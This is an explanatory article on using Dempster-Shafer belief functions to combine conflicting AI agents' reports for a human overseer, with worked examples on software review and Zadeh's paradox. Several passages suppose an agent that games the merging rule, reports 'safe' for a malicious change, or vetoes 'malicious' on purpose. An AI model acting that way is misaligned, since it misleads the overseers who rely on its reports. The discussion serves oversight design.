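# Combining Conflicting Reports from AI Agents with Belief Functions

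## What is a belief function, and what would an overseer use one for?

AI agents are programs, most of which run on large language models, that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. A person who oversees several of them often receives reports that disagree. Dempster-Shafer theory, also called the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical method for combining such reports into one summary. It resembles probability theory, except that a source can put weight on a set of possible answers without dividing the weight among them, and so can express how little it knows. In 1967 the statistician Arthur Dempster, in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, showed how such weights arise and gave a rule for combining sources. Glenn Shafer developed this work into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Shafer (2016) recalls in *A Mathematical Theory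 of Evidence turns 40* that artificial intelligence researchers discovered the book in 1981 and named the theory after both men.

A company might have AI agents review changes to its software. One agent reports that a proposed change is probably safe. Another reports that it is probably faulty and does not rule out malicious intent. The overseer, the person who must decide what to do based on their reports, can approve the change, block it or investigate, and has perhaps a few minutes to choose.

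Overseers run short of time when they have many agents running at once. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats human attention as a scarce resource, since one person may be able to supervise a single agent in detail, but not hundreds. The work then shifts from giving commands to choosing which agents and actions to check. Every interruption causes delay and takes attention, while every decision left to an agent carries some risk of an error that nobody can undo. The overseer cannot reread the code behind each disagreement, so a short summary of the reports would help, provided it keeps the information needed for the decision.

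### What a single probability hides

A single summary number, such as a 50% probability that the change is safe, can describe two very different situations. In one, the agents have tested the change thoroughly and found equally strong evidence that it works and that it does not. In the other, nobody has tested anything, and the 50% reflects only that there are two possible answers. If the change is untested, a first test will probably move the probability a lot. If it has been tested thoroughly, the overseer needs to find out why good evidence points in both directions, and more tests of the same kind may not help.

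Gordon and Shortliffe, in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, describe the same problem in medicine. A patient has jaundice, and the physician is considering four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. A physician who has no evidence about the cause but must state probabilities might assign 0.25 to each. Those probabilities imply more information than the physician has, because someone who knew the four causes to be equally common would assign the same ones.

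In their next example, a finding supports "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. Ordinary probability then requires assigning the remaining 0.4 to "gallstones or cancer", although the finding is not evidence for either. Likewise, in the software case, tests that support "safe" to degree 0.6 do not thereby support a fault to degree 0.4.

A statistician who works only with probabilities can also distinguish ignorance from balanced evidence, by modelling how far new evidence would move the probability. But the overseer usually receives only the probability itself, which doesn't show that difference.

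### Masses, belief and plausibility

A belief function starts from a *frame*, a list of mutually exclusive answers to a question. The user assumes that exactly one answer is true. For the software change, the frame is {S, F, M}, for safe, faulty and malicious. Because the answers must exclude one another, F covers only unintended faults, and a bug planted deliberately belongs under M.

A *mass function* assigns weights, called masses, to sets of answers. Each mass lies between 0 and 1, the masses sum to 1, and the empty set gets none. Mass on a set supports the claim that the answer is in that set, without favoring any answer within it. For example, mass on {F, M} supports "something is wrong with this change" but leaves open whether the cause is accident or intent. Mass on the whole frame {S, F, M} favors no answer, and the theory uses it to measure *ignorance*. A source that has learned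 nothing puts all its mass there. A source that puts all its mass on single answers has an ordinary probability distribution, so probability is a special case of the theory.

*Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2021) illustrates mass with a murder case that has three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness saw the murderer and can report only that it was a man. The witness is also drunk 20% of the time. If he was sober, the murderer is Peter or John, so the testimony puts a mass of 0.8 on {Peter, John}. If he was drunk, his testimony tells the police nothing, so the remaining 0.2 goes on the whole frame, {Peter, John, Mary}. None of it goes to Mary alone, because a drunk witness is not evidence against her. The 0.8 is the probability that the evidence means "Peter or John", and it does not assume that the murderer was chosen at random.

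The two software reviews can be described in the same way. Suppose agent 1 has run the tests and looked into who wrote the change. It assigns a weight of 0.6 to its evidence establishing that the change is safe, 0.2 to it establishing only that the change isn't malicious, and 0.2 to it establishing nothing. Agent 2 has inspected the code and assigns 0.5 to an ordinary fault, 0.2 to "something is wrong", and 0.3 to its evidence establishing nothing.

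| Set of answers | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| {S} | 0.6 | 0 |
| {F} | 0 | 0.5 |
| {S, F} | 0.2 | 0 |
| {F, M} | 0 | 0.2 |
| {S, F, M} (ignorance) | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Two numbers summarise a mass function *m* for any answer or set of answers A. *Belief* is the total mass that implies A. *Plausibility* is the total mass that does not rule A out.

Bel(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B contained in A

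Pl(A) = sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one answer with A = 1 − Bel(not A)

For agent 1, only the mass of 0.6 on {S} implies that the change is safe, but all of its mass is compatible with safety, so its interval for S is 0.6 to 1. Its intervals for F and M are 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 0.2. Agent 2's intervals are 0 to 0.3 for S, 0.5 to 1 for F and 0 to 0.5 for M.

The width of an interval is the mass that supports neither the answer nor its negation. Gordon and Shortliffe point out that total ignorance gives every uncertain answer the interval from 0 to 1, while a probability distribution gives intervals of width zero. The interval describes what the evidence supports and what it fails to exclude. Denœux warns against reading it as a margin of error around some true probability. Some probability distributions always fit between belief and plausibility, but in his account they have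 no particular interpretation.

### Dempster's rule, worked through

*Dempster's rule* merges two mass functions. It multiplies each mass in one report by each mass in the other and gives the product to the intersection of the two sets, that is, to the answers they have in common. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common. The total product mass on these contradictory pairs is the *conflict*, K. The rule drops it and divides everything else by 1 − K, so that the masses again sum to 1. For every non-empty set A:

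m₁₂(A) = [ sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A ] / (1 − K)

K = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅

If K equals 1, the reports contradict each other completely and the rule gives no answer. For the two reviewers there are nine products:

| | Agent 2: {F} 0.5 | Agent 2: {F, M} 0.2 | Agent 2: frame 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: {S} 0.6** | contradiction, 0.30 | contradiction, 0.12 | {S}, 0.18 |
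| **Agent 1: {S, F} 0.2** | {F}, 0.10 | {F}, 0.04 | {S, F}, 0.06 |
| **Agent 1: frame 0.2** | {F}, 0.10 | {F, M}, 0.04 | frame, 0.06 |

The two contradictory cells give K = 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42, which leaves 0.58. The three cells that support {F} total 0.24. Dividing each set's total by 0.58 gives the merged masses: 0.31 on {S}, 0.41 on {F}, 0.10 on {S, F}, 0.07 on {F, M} and 0.10 on the whole frame. Belief and plausibility follow as before.

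| Answer | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (S) | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Faulty (F) | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Malicious (M) | 0 | 0.17 |
| Something is wrong (F or M) | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A result from Denœux gives a quick check on these figures. The merged plausibility of a single answer is the product of its separate plausibilities, after the same rescaling. This gives 1 × 0.3 / 0.58 = 0.52 for S, 0.4 × 1 / 0.58 = 0.69 for F, and 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.58 = 0.17 for M. Someone who wants only the most plausible answer can use these products and skip the grid.

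The overseer learns several things from the table that an average of two probabilities would obscure. An ordinary fault is the best-supported answer, although agent 1 put no mass on it alone. Part of that support comes from the middle cell of the grid, which combines "not malicious" with "something is wrong", because only an unintended fault fits both. Belief in M is zero because neither agent has evidence that specifically indicates malice, but the reports together do not exclude it. If the overseer cares only whether something is wrong, the answer is in the last row.

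Denœux justifies the rescaling, which is the least obvious step, by extending the murder story. The police find a blond hair, and Mary is the only blond suspect. The hair counts as evidence only if somebody cleaned the room before the crime, which has a 60% chance. If the witness was sober and the room was clean, the murderer would have to be both a man and Mary, which is impossible. The police must therefore rule out this combination, which had probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 in advance, and divide the probabilities of the remaining cases by their total, 0.52, just as they would condition any probability on a new fact. The merged masses are then 0.62 on {Peter, John}, 0.23 on {Mary} and 0.15 on the whole frame.

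In the software example, the 0.42 stands for the cases in which agent 1's evidence establishes safety and agent 2's establishes a problem. The rule discards these cases by the same logic. Discarding them also hides the disagreement, because the merged masses sum to 1 whether K was 0.05 or 0.95. An overseer should therefore see K next to the intervals, especially since a high K can make the rule produce strange results.

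The rule conveniently lets the overseer merge reports in any order, and a report of total ignorance rightly leaves the result unchanged. But a report that gives each answer a probability of one third changes the result a good deal, because merging any mass function with a probability distribution yields a probability distribution, which removes all the ignorance. For example, merging Agent 1's report with "one third each" gives 0.625 for S, 0.25 for F and 0.125 for M, with intervals of width zero. A system that makes its agents answer in plain probabilities therefore loses most of what the method offers before any merging begins.

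The 50% from earlier can now be taken apart. Reduce the question to "safe or not safe", and let two agents produce evidence of equal strength on opposite sides. By symmetry a single probability would be 50% in every row of this table:

| Evidence on each side | Belief in "safe" | Plausibility of "safe" | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak (0.1) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Strong (0.95) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.90 |

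The width of the interval shows how much evidence there is, but an overseer also needs K, which measures the conflict between reports. An interval close to 0.5 could come from two strong reports that contradict each other, or from a single agent that knew the odds were even. Only the K of 0.90 shows that this one came from contradictory reports.

### What the rule takes for granted

The merged intervals look equally precise whether or not the assumptions behind them hold, so the overseer has to check these separately.

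The frame must be complete. Denœux calls this assumption questionable for some problems, such as risk analysis, where many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw the scenario. A software change might do exactly what the request asked for when the request itself was a mistake. None of S, F and M describes that case well, but the masses will still sum to 1 over the three. Adding a fourth answer, "something else", is a partial remedy, since agents can then leave mass on sets that include it. The frame must also be fine enough. In Shafer's burglary example, if the evidence suggests an inside job, the frame has to distinguish insiders from outsiders to represent that evidence.

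The rule assumes that both sources are reliable. Agent 1's mass function already allows for the chance that its tests show nothing. Apart from that chance, the rule treats both reports as true, so it intersects their sets. If the overseer were sure only that at least one of the two agents was reliable, any answer in either set would remain possible, and the overseer would need a different rule.

The evidence must also be independent. The products in the grid are correct only if learning that agent 1's evidence is sound would not change the chance that agent 2's is. Shafer required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". He traces the simplest case to Bishop George Hooper in the seventeenth century: if two independent witnesses with reliabilities p₁ and p₂ testify to the same event, the degree of belief in it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two agents that each give 0.6 to "safe" therefore produce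 a combined belief of 0.84, which is far too high if both read the same test log.

Critics complained that Shafer offered no test for independence, only intuition, whereas probability theory at least defines the term. Shafer replied that Bayesian updating needs the same kind of intuitive judgement, and that in both theories people must make it before they apply the formal rules. The reply seems fair, but it is little help to an overseer whose agents may share a model, training data and tools, and so may not be independent.

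### Discounting a source

An overseer who does not fully trust an agent can weaken its report before merging it. This is *discounting*. With a degree of trust t between 0 and 1, the overseer multiplies every mass by t and adds the missing 1 − t to the whole frame:

mₜ(A) = t × m(A) for every set A other than the whole frame

mₜ(frame) = t × m(frame) + (1 − t)

With t = 1 the report is unchanged, and with t = 0 it becomes total ignorance and has no effect on the combined result. For every set A other than the whole frame, belief falls to t × Bel(A). The plausibility of any non-empty set rises to t × Pl(A) + (1 − t), a result that *Discounting and Combination Operations in Evidential Reasoning* (2013) derives in terms of the rate of distrust, 1 − t. The interval therefore widens at both ends unless an end is already 0 or 1. The drunk witness example applied discounting with t = 0.8 to a flat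 statement that the murderer was a man.

Suppose the overseer trusts agent 1 to degree 0.8 and agent 2 fully. Agent 1's masses become 0.48 on {S}, 0.16 on {S, F} and 0.36 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives K = 0.34 and intervals of 0.22 to 0.45 for S, 0.44 to 0.78 for F and 0 to 0.27 for M. Belief in safety falls. The plausibility of malice rises from 0.17 to 0.27 without any new evidence of malice, because discounting weakens agent 1's evidence against it.

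The discounting formula moves the lost mass to ignorance, never to the opposite answer. This fits a source like the one Denœux describes, a machine that broadcasts true messages in its normal mode and behaves entirely unpredictably in its faulty mode. A careless agent may be like that, but an agent that reports "safe" because the change is malicious is not, so discounting alone does not handle it.

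Shafer mentions a system by the computer scientist John Lowrance that came into wide use in federal intelligence agencies, a setting similar to the overseer's. Analysts entered their judgements on a graded scale, and the software combined the resulting arguments using discounting and Dempster's rule. The formula does not supply the value of t for either analysts or AI agents, so the overseer has to take it from a record of the agent's past reports, or else from judgement.

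## Why does Dempster's rule give strange results when reports conflict?

When two reports contradict each other almost completely, Dempster's rule discards nearly all of the combined mass, and rescaling the remainder can turn a tiny mass into certainty. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who introduced fuzzy sets, gave the standard example in a 1979 memorandum. Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lies in the rule or in the reports.

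### Zadeh's example

Two doctors examine a patient and agree that the cause is meningitis (M), concussion (C) or a brain tumour (T). Doctor 1 puts a mass of 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a tumour. Doctor 2 puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. Neither leaves any mass on ignorance, so the grid has only four cells:

| | Doctor 2: {C} 0.99 | Doctor 2: {T} 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor 1: {M} 0.99** | contradiction, 0.9801 | contradiction, 0.0099 |
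| **Doctor 1: {T} 0.01** | contradiction, 0.0099 | {T}, 0.0001 |

The three contradictory cells sum to K = 0.9999. The remaining cell holds 0.0001, and dividing it by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1. The merged report is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Bychkova, Bychkov and Lytvynchuk (2025), in *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, describe this as insignificant agreement amplified into complete certainty. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the rule returns 1 for any positive masses on the tumour, so the result would be the same if each doctor had given it one chance in a million.

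Ordinary probability gives the same answer. Suppose a statistician starts by considering the three diseases equally likely and treats the two examinations as independent given the disease. Under Bayes' theorem, the statistician multiplies the doctors' probabilities for each disease and rescales the results. Meningitis gets 0.99 × 0 = 0, concussion gets 0 × 0.99 = 0, and a tumour gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which rescales to 1. Other starting probabilities give the same result, provided the tumour's is above zero. Anyone who rejects Dempster's rule because of this example therefore has to explain why Bayes' theorem is acceptable.

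The result occurs because each doctor gives the other's diagnosis zero mass, treating it as impossible. A tumour is then the only disease that neither doctor excludes. The next table shows what happens if each doctor instead moves a small mass from their own diagnosis to the other's and keeps 0.01 on a tumour.

| Mass on the other doctor's diagnosis | Merged M | Merged C | Merged T |
|---|---|---|---|
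| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Brodzik and Enders (2011), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, note that small non-zero masses partly relieve the problem, but they doubt that choosing a mass arbitrarily is a good way to resolve a contradiction. Their doubt seems justified, because the diagnosis depends on whether a doctor meant zero, one in ten thousand or one in a hundred, and few doctors could say which.

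Dezert, Tchamova and Han looked for physical evidence against the rule in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. They designed a circuit with three lamps and two branches, and tuned the currents in each branch to match one doctor's report, with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. With both branches on, the lamps for the two main diagnoses each received about 45% of the current and the tumour lamp about 10%. They conclude that nature does not follow Dempster's rule. But currents from parallel branches add up, so the circuit was bound to produce something close to an average, and the result doesn't show what a person should infer from two medical opinions.

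### How defenders of the rule reply

In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, Shafer justifies the rescaling with a story about coded messages. Betty knows the answer to a question and writes down a true statement about it. Sally picks a code at random from a list and uses it to encode the statement. The receiver knows the list and the probability of each code, but not which one Sally picked, so he decodes the message with every code in turn. The probability of each code becomes the mass on the statement it produces. If a code produces a contradiction, Sally cannot have used it, so the receiver strikes it out and rescales the probabilities of the others.

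Two messages work the same way, with pairs of codes. In Zadeh's example, three of the four pairs produce contradictions, leaving only the pair in which both messages mean "tumour". If both messages are true, "tumour" is the correct conclusion from those reports.

Shafer's defence holds only if the person who chooses the message does not do so in a systematically misleading way. Shafer notes that if Betty knew the codes and their probabilities, she might be able to pick a message that makes the rescaling misleading. An AI agent that knows how the overseer merges reports, and wants a particular result, is in much the same position.

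Rolf Haenni, a computer scientist, replied to Zadeh in 2005 that the example models the doctors badly, since no source is perfectly reliable. Discounting shows how much this matters. With trust of 0.9 in each doctor, Doctor 1's masses become 0.891 on {M}, 0.009 on {T} and 0.1 on the whole frame, and Doctor 2's change in the same way. The products that survive are:

- {M}: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- {C}: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
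- {T}: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019
- whole frame: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

These add up to 0.190, so K is 0.81. Dividing by 0.190 gives the middle column below.

| | Full trust | Trust 0.9 | Trust 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0 | 0.469 | 0.490 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.469 | 0.490 |
| Tumour | 1 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Ignorance | 0 | 0.053 | 0.005 |

This is close to what most people would conclude from the two reports. A tumour becomes the best-supported diagnosis only if trust in each doctor exceeds about 0.9999.

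With the same numbers, the contradiction now makes it likely that one of the doctors is unreliable. Before the reports are compared, the chance that both doctors are reliable is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Afterwards it is 0.04%, because both can be reliable only if the patient has a tumour. The chance that exactly one is reliable rises from 18% to about 95%. Shafer describes the simplest case, in which a listener who knows that a witness's statement is false concludes that the witness is unreliable and gives the testimony no weight. Zadeh's original version doesn't allow such a conclusion, because its masses assign no probability to a doctor being unreliable.

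*DSmT*, which presents Jean Dezert and Florentin Smarandache's rival theory, objects that Haenni solves a modified example and leaves the original unsolved. That is true, but the original describes two infallible doctors who almost certainly contradict each other. If they were infallible, "tumour" would be the right answer.

Philippe Smets preferred not to rescale. He left the contradictory mass on the empty set, the set that contains no answers. Zadeh's example then gives 0.0001 on a tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set. Smets read a large mass there as a sign that the frame may lack the true answer, or that a source is wrong. For example, Zadeh's patient might have a fourth disease. Two software agents that contradict each other might have reviewed different versions of the same change.

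*A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* criticizes this result for giving very little information. The result does give little information about the disease, but it shows the physician that the reports conflict, which is the most important thing to know here. Bychkova and colleagues similarly recommend showing K to the user as a warning and never using it for rescaling. Neither proposal identifies the cause of the conflict, so someone still has to find out whether the problem is in the frame or a source.

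### When the numbers are frequencies

Zadeh's remedy was to restrict when people may combine evidence. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013; written in 1986) describes a table with one row for each individual in a population. Each source fills in a column with the set of values it considers possible for each individual, and the mass of a set is the share of rows in which it appears in that column. Two sources are combinable only if some table fits both sources' masses and the two sets in every row share at least one value. Zadeh's doctors fail this test because Doctor 1 has {M} in 99% of rows, and {M} shares no value with any set that Doctor 2 uses.

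The test is so strict that two probability distributions over single answers pass only if they are identical. The two software reviewers from the earlier example also fail, because agent 1 has {S} in 60% of rows, while agent 2's only set that allows S is the whole frame, which appears in 30% of rows. An overseer who applied the test could rarely merge reports that disagree, which is when merging would be most useful.

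Brodzik and Enders identify a case where the restriction makes sense. In a software version of their example, one set of records shows that 1/4 of past changes were safe and 3/4 were either faulty or malicious. Another set, covering the same changes, shows that 1/2 were either safe or faulty and 1/2 were malicious. Subtraction gives the true shares, which are 1/4 safe, 1/4 faulty and 1/2 malicious. Dempster's rule gives 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7. The error is large even though K is only 0.125. In their general version of the example, the two methods agree only when K is zero.

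Both sets of records describe one fixed distribution, so they are not independent evidence about a single case. Shafer likewise warns against using Dempster's rule to combine belief functions when more than one of them comes from a stable relationship of this kind, such as a known frequency. An overseer can therefore use the rule to merge one agent's test results with another agent's code inspection, but should not use it to merge two agents' statistics about past changes.

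### A report that has no effect

In *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, Tchamova and Dezert (2012) argue that the rule can fail at any level of conflict K, although people often conclude from Zadeh's example of extreme conflict that it is safe when K is low. In the paper's example, two equally reliable doctors consider three diseases, A, B and C. Doctor 1 puts a mass of *a* on {A} and 1 − *a* on {A, B}. Doctor 2 puts b₁ on {A, B}, b₂ on the whole frame and the rest on {C}.

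Everything in Doctor 1's report contradicts {C}, so K = 1 − b₁ − b₂. The remaining products are:

- {A}: a × (b₁ + b₂)
- {A, B}: (1 − a) × (b₁ + b₂)

Rescaling divides both by b₁ + b₂ and gives back *a* and 1 − *a*, exactly what Doctor 1 reported. Here are two versions of Doctor 2's report, with *a* = 0.7:

| Set | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2, mild | Doctor 2, strong | Merged, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
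| {A} | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| {A, B} | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| {C} | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whole frame | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 |
| K | | 0.1 | 0.9 | |

Doctor 2's opinion is informative, but it doesn't change the result, whether K is 0.1 or 0.9. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of a source.

This happens because Doctor 1's report gives C a plausibility of zero. Once C is ruled out, Doctor 2's two remaining sets, {A, B} and the whole frame, both mean "A or B", which Doctor 1 has already said. Doctor 2's report helps distinguish C from the other diseases, but not A from B.

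Tchamova and Dezert consider the obvious defense of the rule, that it conditions correctly because Doctor 2's report is uninformative if C is impossible. They reject this as fallacious because it treats one doctor's partial knowledge as absolute truth and adjusts the other doctor's report to fit, even though the two doctors were supposed to count equally.

The reply is right about the mathematics. Doctor 1 leaves no mass on ignorance, so the rule takes the whole report as true. The unequal treatment comes from the reports, since Doctor 2 allows for A and B but Doctor 1 rules out C. Tchamova and Dezert are right about practice, because a real doctor who omits a disease has seldom proved it impossible. Lowering trust in Doctor 1 to 0.9 is enough to change the result. Doctor 2's strong report then raises the belief in C from 0 to 0.47, making C the best-supported disease, while the mild report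 raises it only to 0.01.

The same paper also claims to prove that the whole theory rests on a contradiction. It argues that Dempster's rule lets one source exclude an answer absolutely, yet gives no result when two sources each exclude everything the other allows. This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because in that case K equals 1, so the premises are inconsistent and no answer fits them all. Probability theory likewise leaves conditioning on an event of probability zero undefined in cases like this one.

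### What K measures

K isn't a reliable test of whether to accept a merged result, although the usual advice is to check it first. The example of the two doctors shows that a low K doesn't guarantee that both reports affect the result. A high K can also occur when the reports agree. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that users have no theory for deciding beforehand whether to trust the rule.

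Suppose two agents each put 0.72 on "safe", 0.18 on "not safe" and 0.10 on ignorance. The contradictory products sum to K = 0.72 × 0.18 + 0.18 × 0.72, or about 0.26, even though the reports are identical. K is high because each report splits its mass between the two answers, and the rule multiplies the "safe" part of one by the "not safe" part of the other. If both agents give each of ten answers a probability of one tenth, K is 0.9. K also grows with the number of reports. With five copies of the 0.72 report it reaches 0.63, so a warning threshold that suits two agents will keep going off with ten.

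A distance between mass functions comes closer to what people mean by disagreement. Anne-Laure Jousselme and two colleagues proposed a widely used one in 2001:

d(m₁, m₂) = √( ½ × sum over all pairs of sets A, B of [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] × [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] × |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| )

Here |A| is the number of answers in A. The last factor is 1 when two sets are the same, 0 when they have nothing in common, and between 0 and 1 when they partly overlap. A report of {F} is therefore closer to {F, M} than to {S}. The distance is 0 for identical reports and 1 for two reports that express certainty in incompatible answers.

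| Two reports | K | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical: 0.72, 0.18 and 0.10 ignorance | 0.26 | 0 |
| Identical: one third on each of three answers | 0.67 | 0 |
| Certainty of "safe", and total ignorance over {S, F, M} | 0 | 0.82 |
| The two software reviewers | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Zadeh's doctors | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

The third row shows why distance cannot replace K. An agent that knows the answer and an agent that knows nothing submit very different reports, but the reports don't contradict each other. The overseer therefore needs both numbers. When both are high, as with Zadeh's doctors, the agents hold incompatible views. When K is high but the distance is small, the agents share the same uncertainty, so asking them to settle their differences would not help.

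### What the overseer should check

A merged result can assign nearly all belief to an answer that no agent rated as likely. When that happens, the overseer should go back to the separate reports and find out why they conflict before approving or blocking anything. K is very high in these cases, so the failure is easy to notice if the system displays K.

It is harder to notice when a report has no effect on the combined result, because K may be only 0.1. A simple test is to combine the reports again, leaving out one agent each time. If leaving out an informative report changes nothing, the overseer should look for a zero in another agent's report. The result can also stay the same because the omitted report agrees with an agent that was already certain, so the overseer has to read the reports to find out which explanation is right.

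The most serious problem is that any agent can veto an answer. The rule multiplies the agents' plausibilities for each answer, so if one agent gives an answer zero plausibility, the combined plausibility is zero whatever the others report. The order of the reports doesn't matter, so a veto also cancels evidence that arrived earlier.

For example, nine agents with independent evidence each put 0.5 on "malicious" and 0.5 on ignorance. Their combined belief that the software change is malicious is 0.998. A tenth agent then puts all its mass on {S, F}, which excludes malice. The merged belief in malice falls to 0, and the belief that the change is *not* malicious becomes 1. The tenth agent may have had no evidence about malice. It may have rounded a small probability down to zero, or only considered whether the code works. A compromised agent could also exclude malice on purpose.

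A new combination rule doesn't necessarily remove the veto. Aragão and Alcântara (2024), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, designed a rule that keeps the merged report from matching Doctor 1's, but it still gives disease C a value of zero. Bychkova and colleagues propose scoring how possible each answer is and keeping the lower of two sources' scores. They report that meningitis and concussion both remain fully possible in Zadeh's example, but by their own formula both should get 0, because each doctor considers the other's diagnosis impossible. Some other rules remove the veto by moving the conflicting mass to other sets instead of dropping it.

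Within Dempster's rule, the remedy is to accept a zero only where an answer is logically impossible, and otherwise to leave some mass on the whole frame in every report. Bayesian statisticians similarly avoid probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, a precaution they call Cromwell's rule. But the merged belief depends heavily on how much mass is left. If the overseer trusts the tenth agent to degree 0.99, the merged belief in malice is 0.84, while at 0.9999 it is 0.05. The decision to approve or block could therefore depend on a difference in trust that would take thousands of past reports to measure.

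## What do other combination rules do with the conflict?

Most alternatives to Dempster's rule start from the same grid of products and differ only in what they do with the contradictory cells. Let m∩(A) stand for the product mass that falls on a set A before any rescaling:

m∩(A) = sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = A

The conflict K is then m∩(∅), the product mass on the empty set. Many rules fit a single formula, in which the weights w(A) lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. For every non-empty set A:

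m(A) = m∩(A) + w(A) × K

Smarandache and Dezert report in *The SDL Combination Rule of Evidence* that the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki published this formula in 1991 and that three other researchers later arrived at it independently. Each choice of weights gives a different rule, so there are infinitely many. Dempster's rule makes w(A) proportional to m∩(A), so a set can gain mass from a conflict that didn't involve it. In the software reviews, {S, F} rises from 0.06 to 0.10, although every contradiction was between {S} and either {F} or {F, M}.

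### Where each rule sends the contradictory mass

Smets's rule keeps the products as they are and leaves K on the empty set:

m(A) = m∩(A) for every non-empty set A, and m(∅) = K

The two reviews then have 0.42 on the empty set, which Smets would take as a sign that an answer is missing or a source is mistaken. Pichon and Denœux (2010) argue formally for the rule in *The Unnormalized Dempster’s Rule of Combination*. They break each report that leaves some mass on ignorance into simple pieces of evidence. They then consider rules that combine the weights of those pieces and let a report of total ignorance change nothing. Among these rules, Smets's gives the least committed result, the one that adds least to what the evidence justifies.

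Smets's method delays rescaling until someone has to make a decision, then divides by 1 − K to produce probabilities. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, objects that this hides the conflict at the end instead of at the start.

Ronald Yager, a computer scientist, took conflict as a sign that the combined result is unreliable. His rule moves K to ignorance:

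m(A) = m∩(A) for every non-empty set A other than the whole frame

m(frame) = m∩(frame) + K

For the reviews, Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, which becomes 0.06 + 0.42 = 0.48. This is cautious, but it discards information about what the agents disagreed on. Most of the conflict, 0.30 out of 0.42, was between "safe" and "an ordinary fault". The rule moves that mass to a set that also contains "malicious", and the plausibility of malice rises to 0.52.

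Didier Dubois and Henri Prade were more specific. They assumed that when two sources contradict each other, one of them is right, so the answer lies in the union of the two sets:

m(A) = m∩(A) + sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅ and B ∪ C = A

The 0.30 now goes to {S, F}, and only the 0.12 from the conflict between {S} and {F, M} goes to the whole frame. The plausibility of malice is 0.22. Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, ask what happens when neither source is right, a case the rule does not cover.

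The disjunctive rule is similar but more cautious. It takes the union of every pair of sets, whether or not they conflict. It suits an overseer who is sure only that at least one agent is reliable. For the two reviews, it assigns 0.40 to {S, F} and 0.60 to ignorance, which is safe but gives the overseer very little information.

Smarandache and Dezert's own rule is the fifth version of what they call proportional conflict redistribution, or PCR5. It takes each contradictory product separately and returns it to the two sets that produced it, in proportion to the masses the agents gave them. For every non-empty set A:

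m(A) = m∩(A) + sum over all sets B with A ∩ B = ∅ of [ m₁(A)² × m₂(B) / (m₁(A) + m₂(B)) + m₂(A)² × m₁(B) / (m₂(A) + m₁(B)) ]

In the reviews, the product 0.30 came from 0.6 on {S} and 0.5 on {F}, so {S} gets back 0.30 × 0.6/1.1 = 0.164 and {F} gets back 0.136. The product 0.12 came from 0.6 on {S} and 0.2 on {F, M}, so {S} gets back 0.09 and {F, M} gets back 0.03.

Averaging skips the grid altogether. For n reports:

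m(A) = [m₁(A) + … + mₙ(A)] / n

In 2000, Catherine Murphy proposed averaging the n reports, then using Dempster's rule to combine the average with itself n − 1 times. The second step lets belief grow when several agents agree, which averaging alone does not. Some accounts, including Smarandache and Dezert's, describe her rule as only the average.

### The two software reviews under each rule

| | Dempster | Smets | Yager | Dubois–Prade | PCR5 | Average | Murphy |
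|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.434 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| {F} | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.376 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| {S, F} | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| {F, M} | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Whole frame | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief in "something is wrong" | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
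| Plausibility of "malicious" | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

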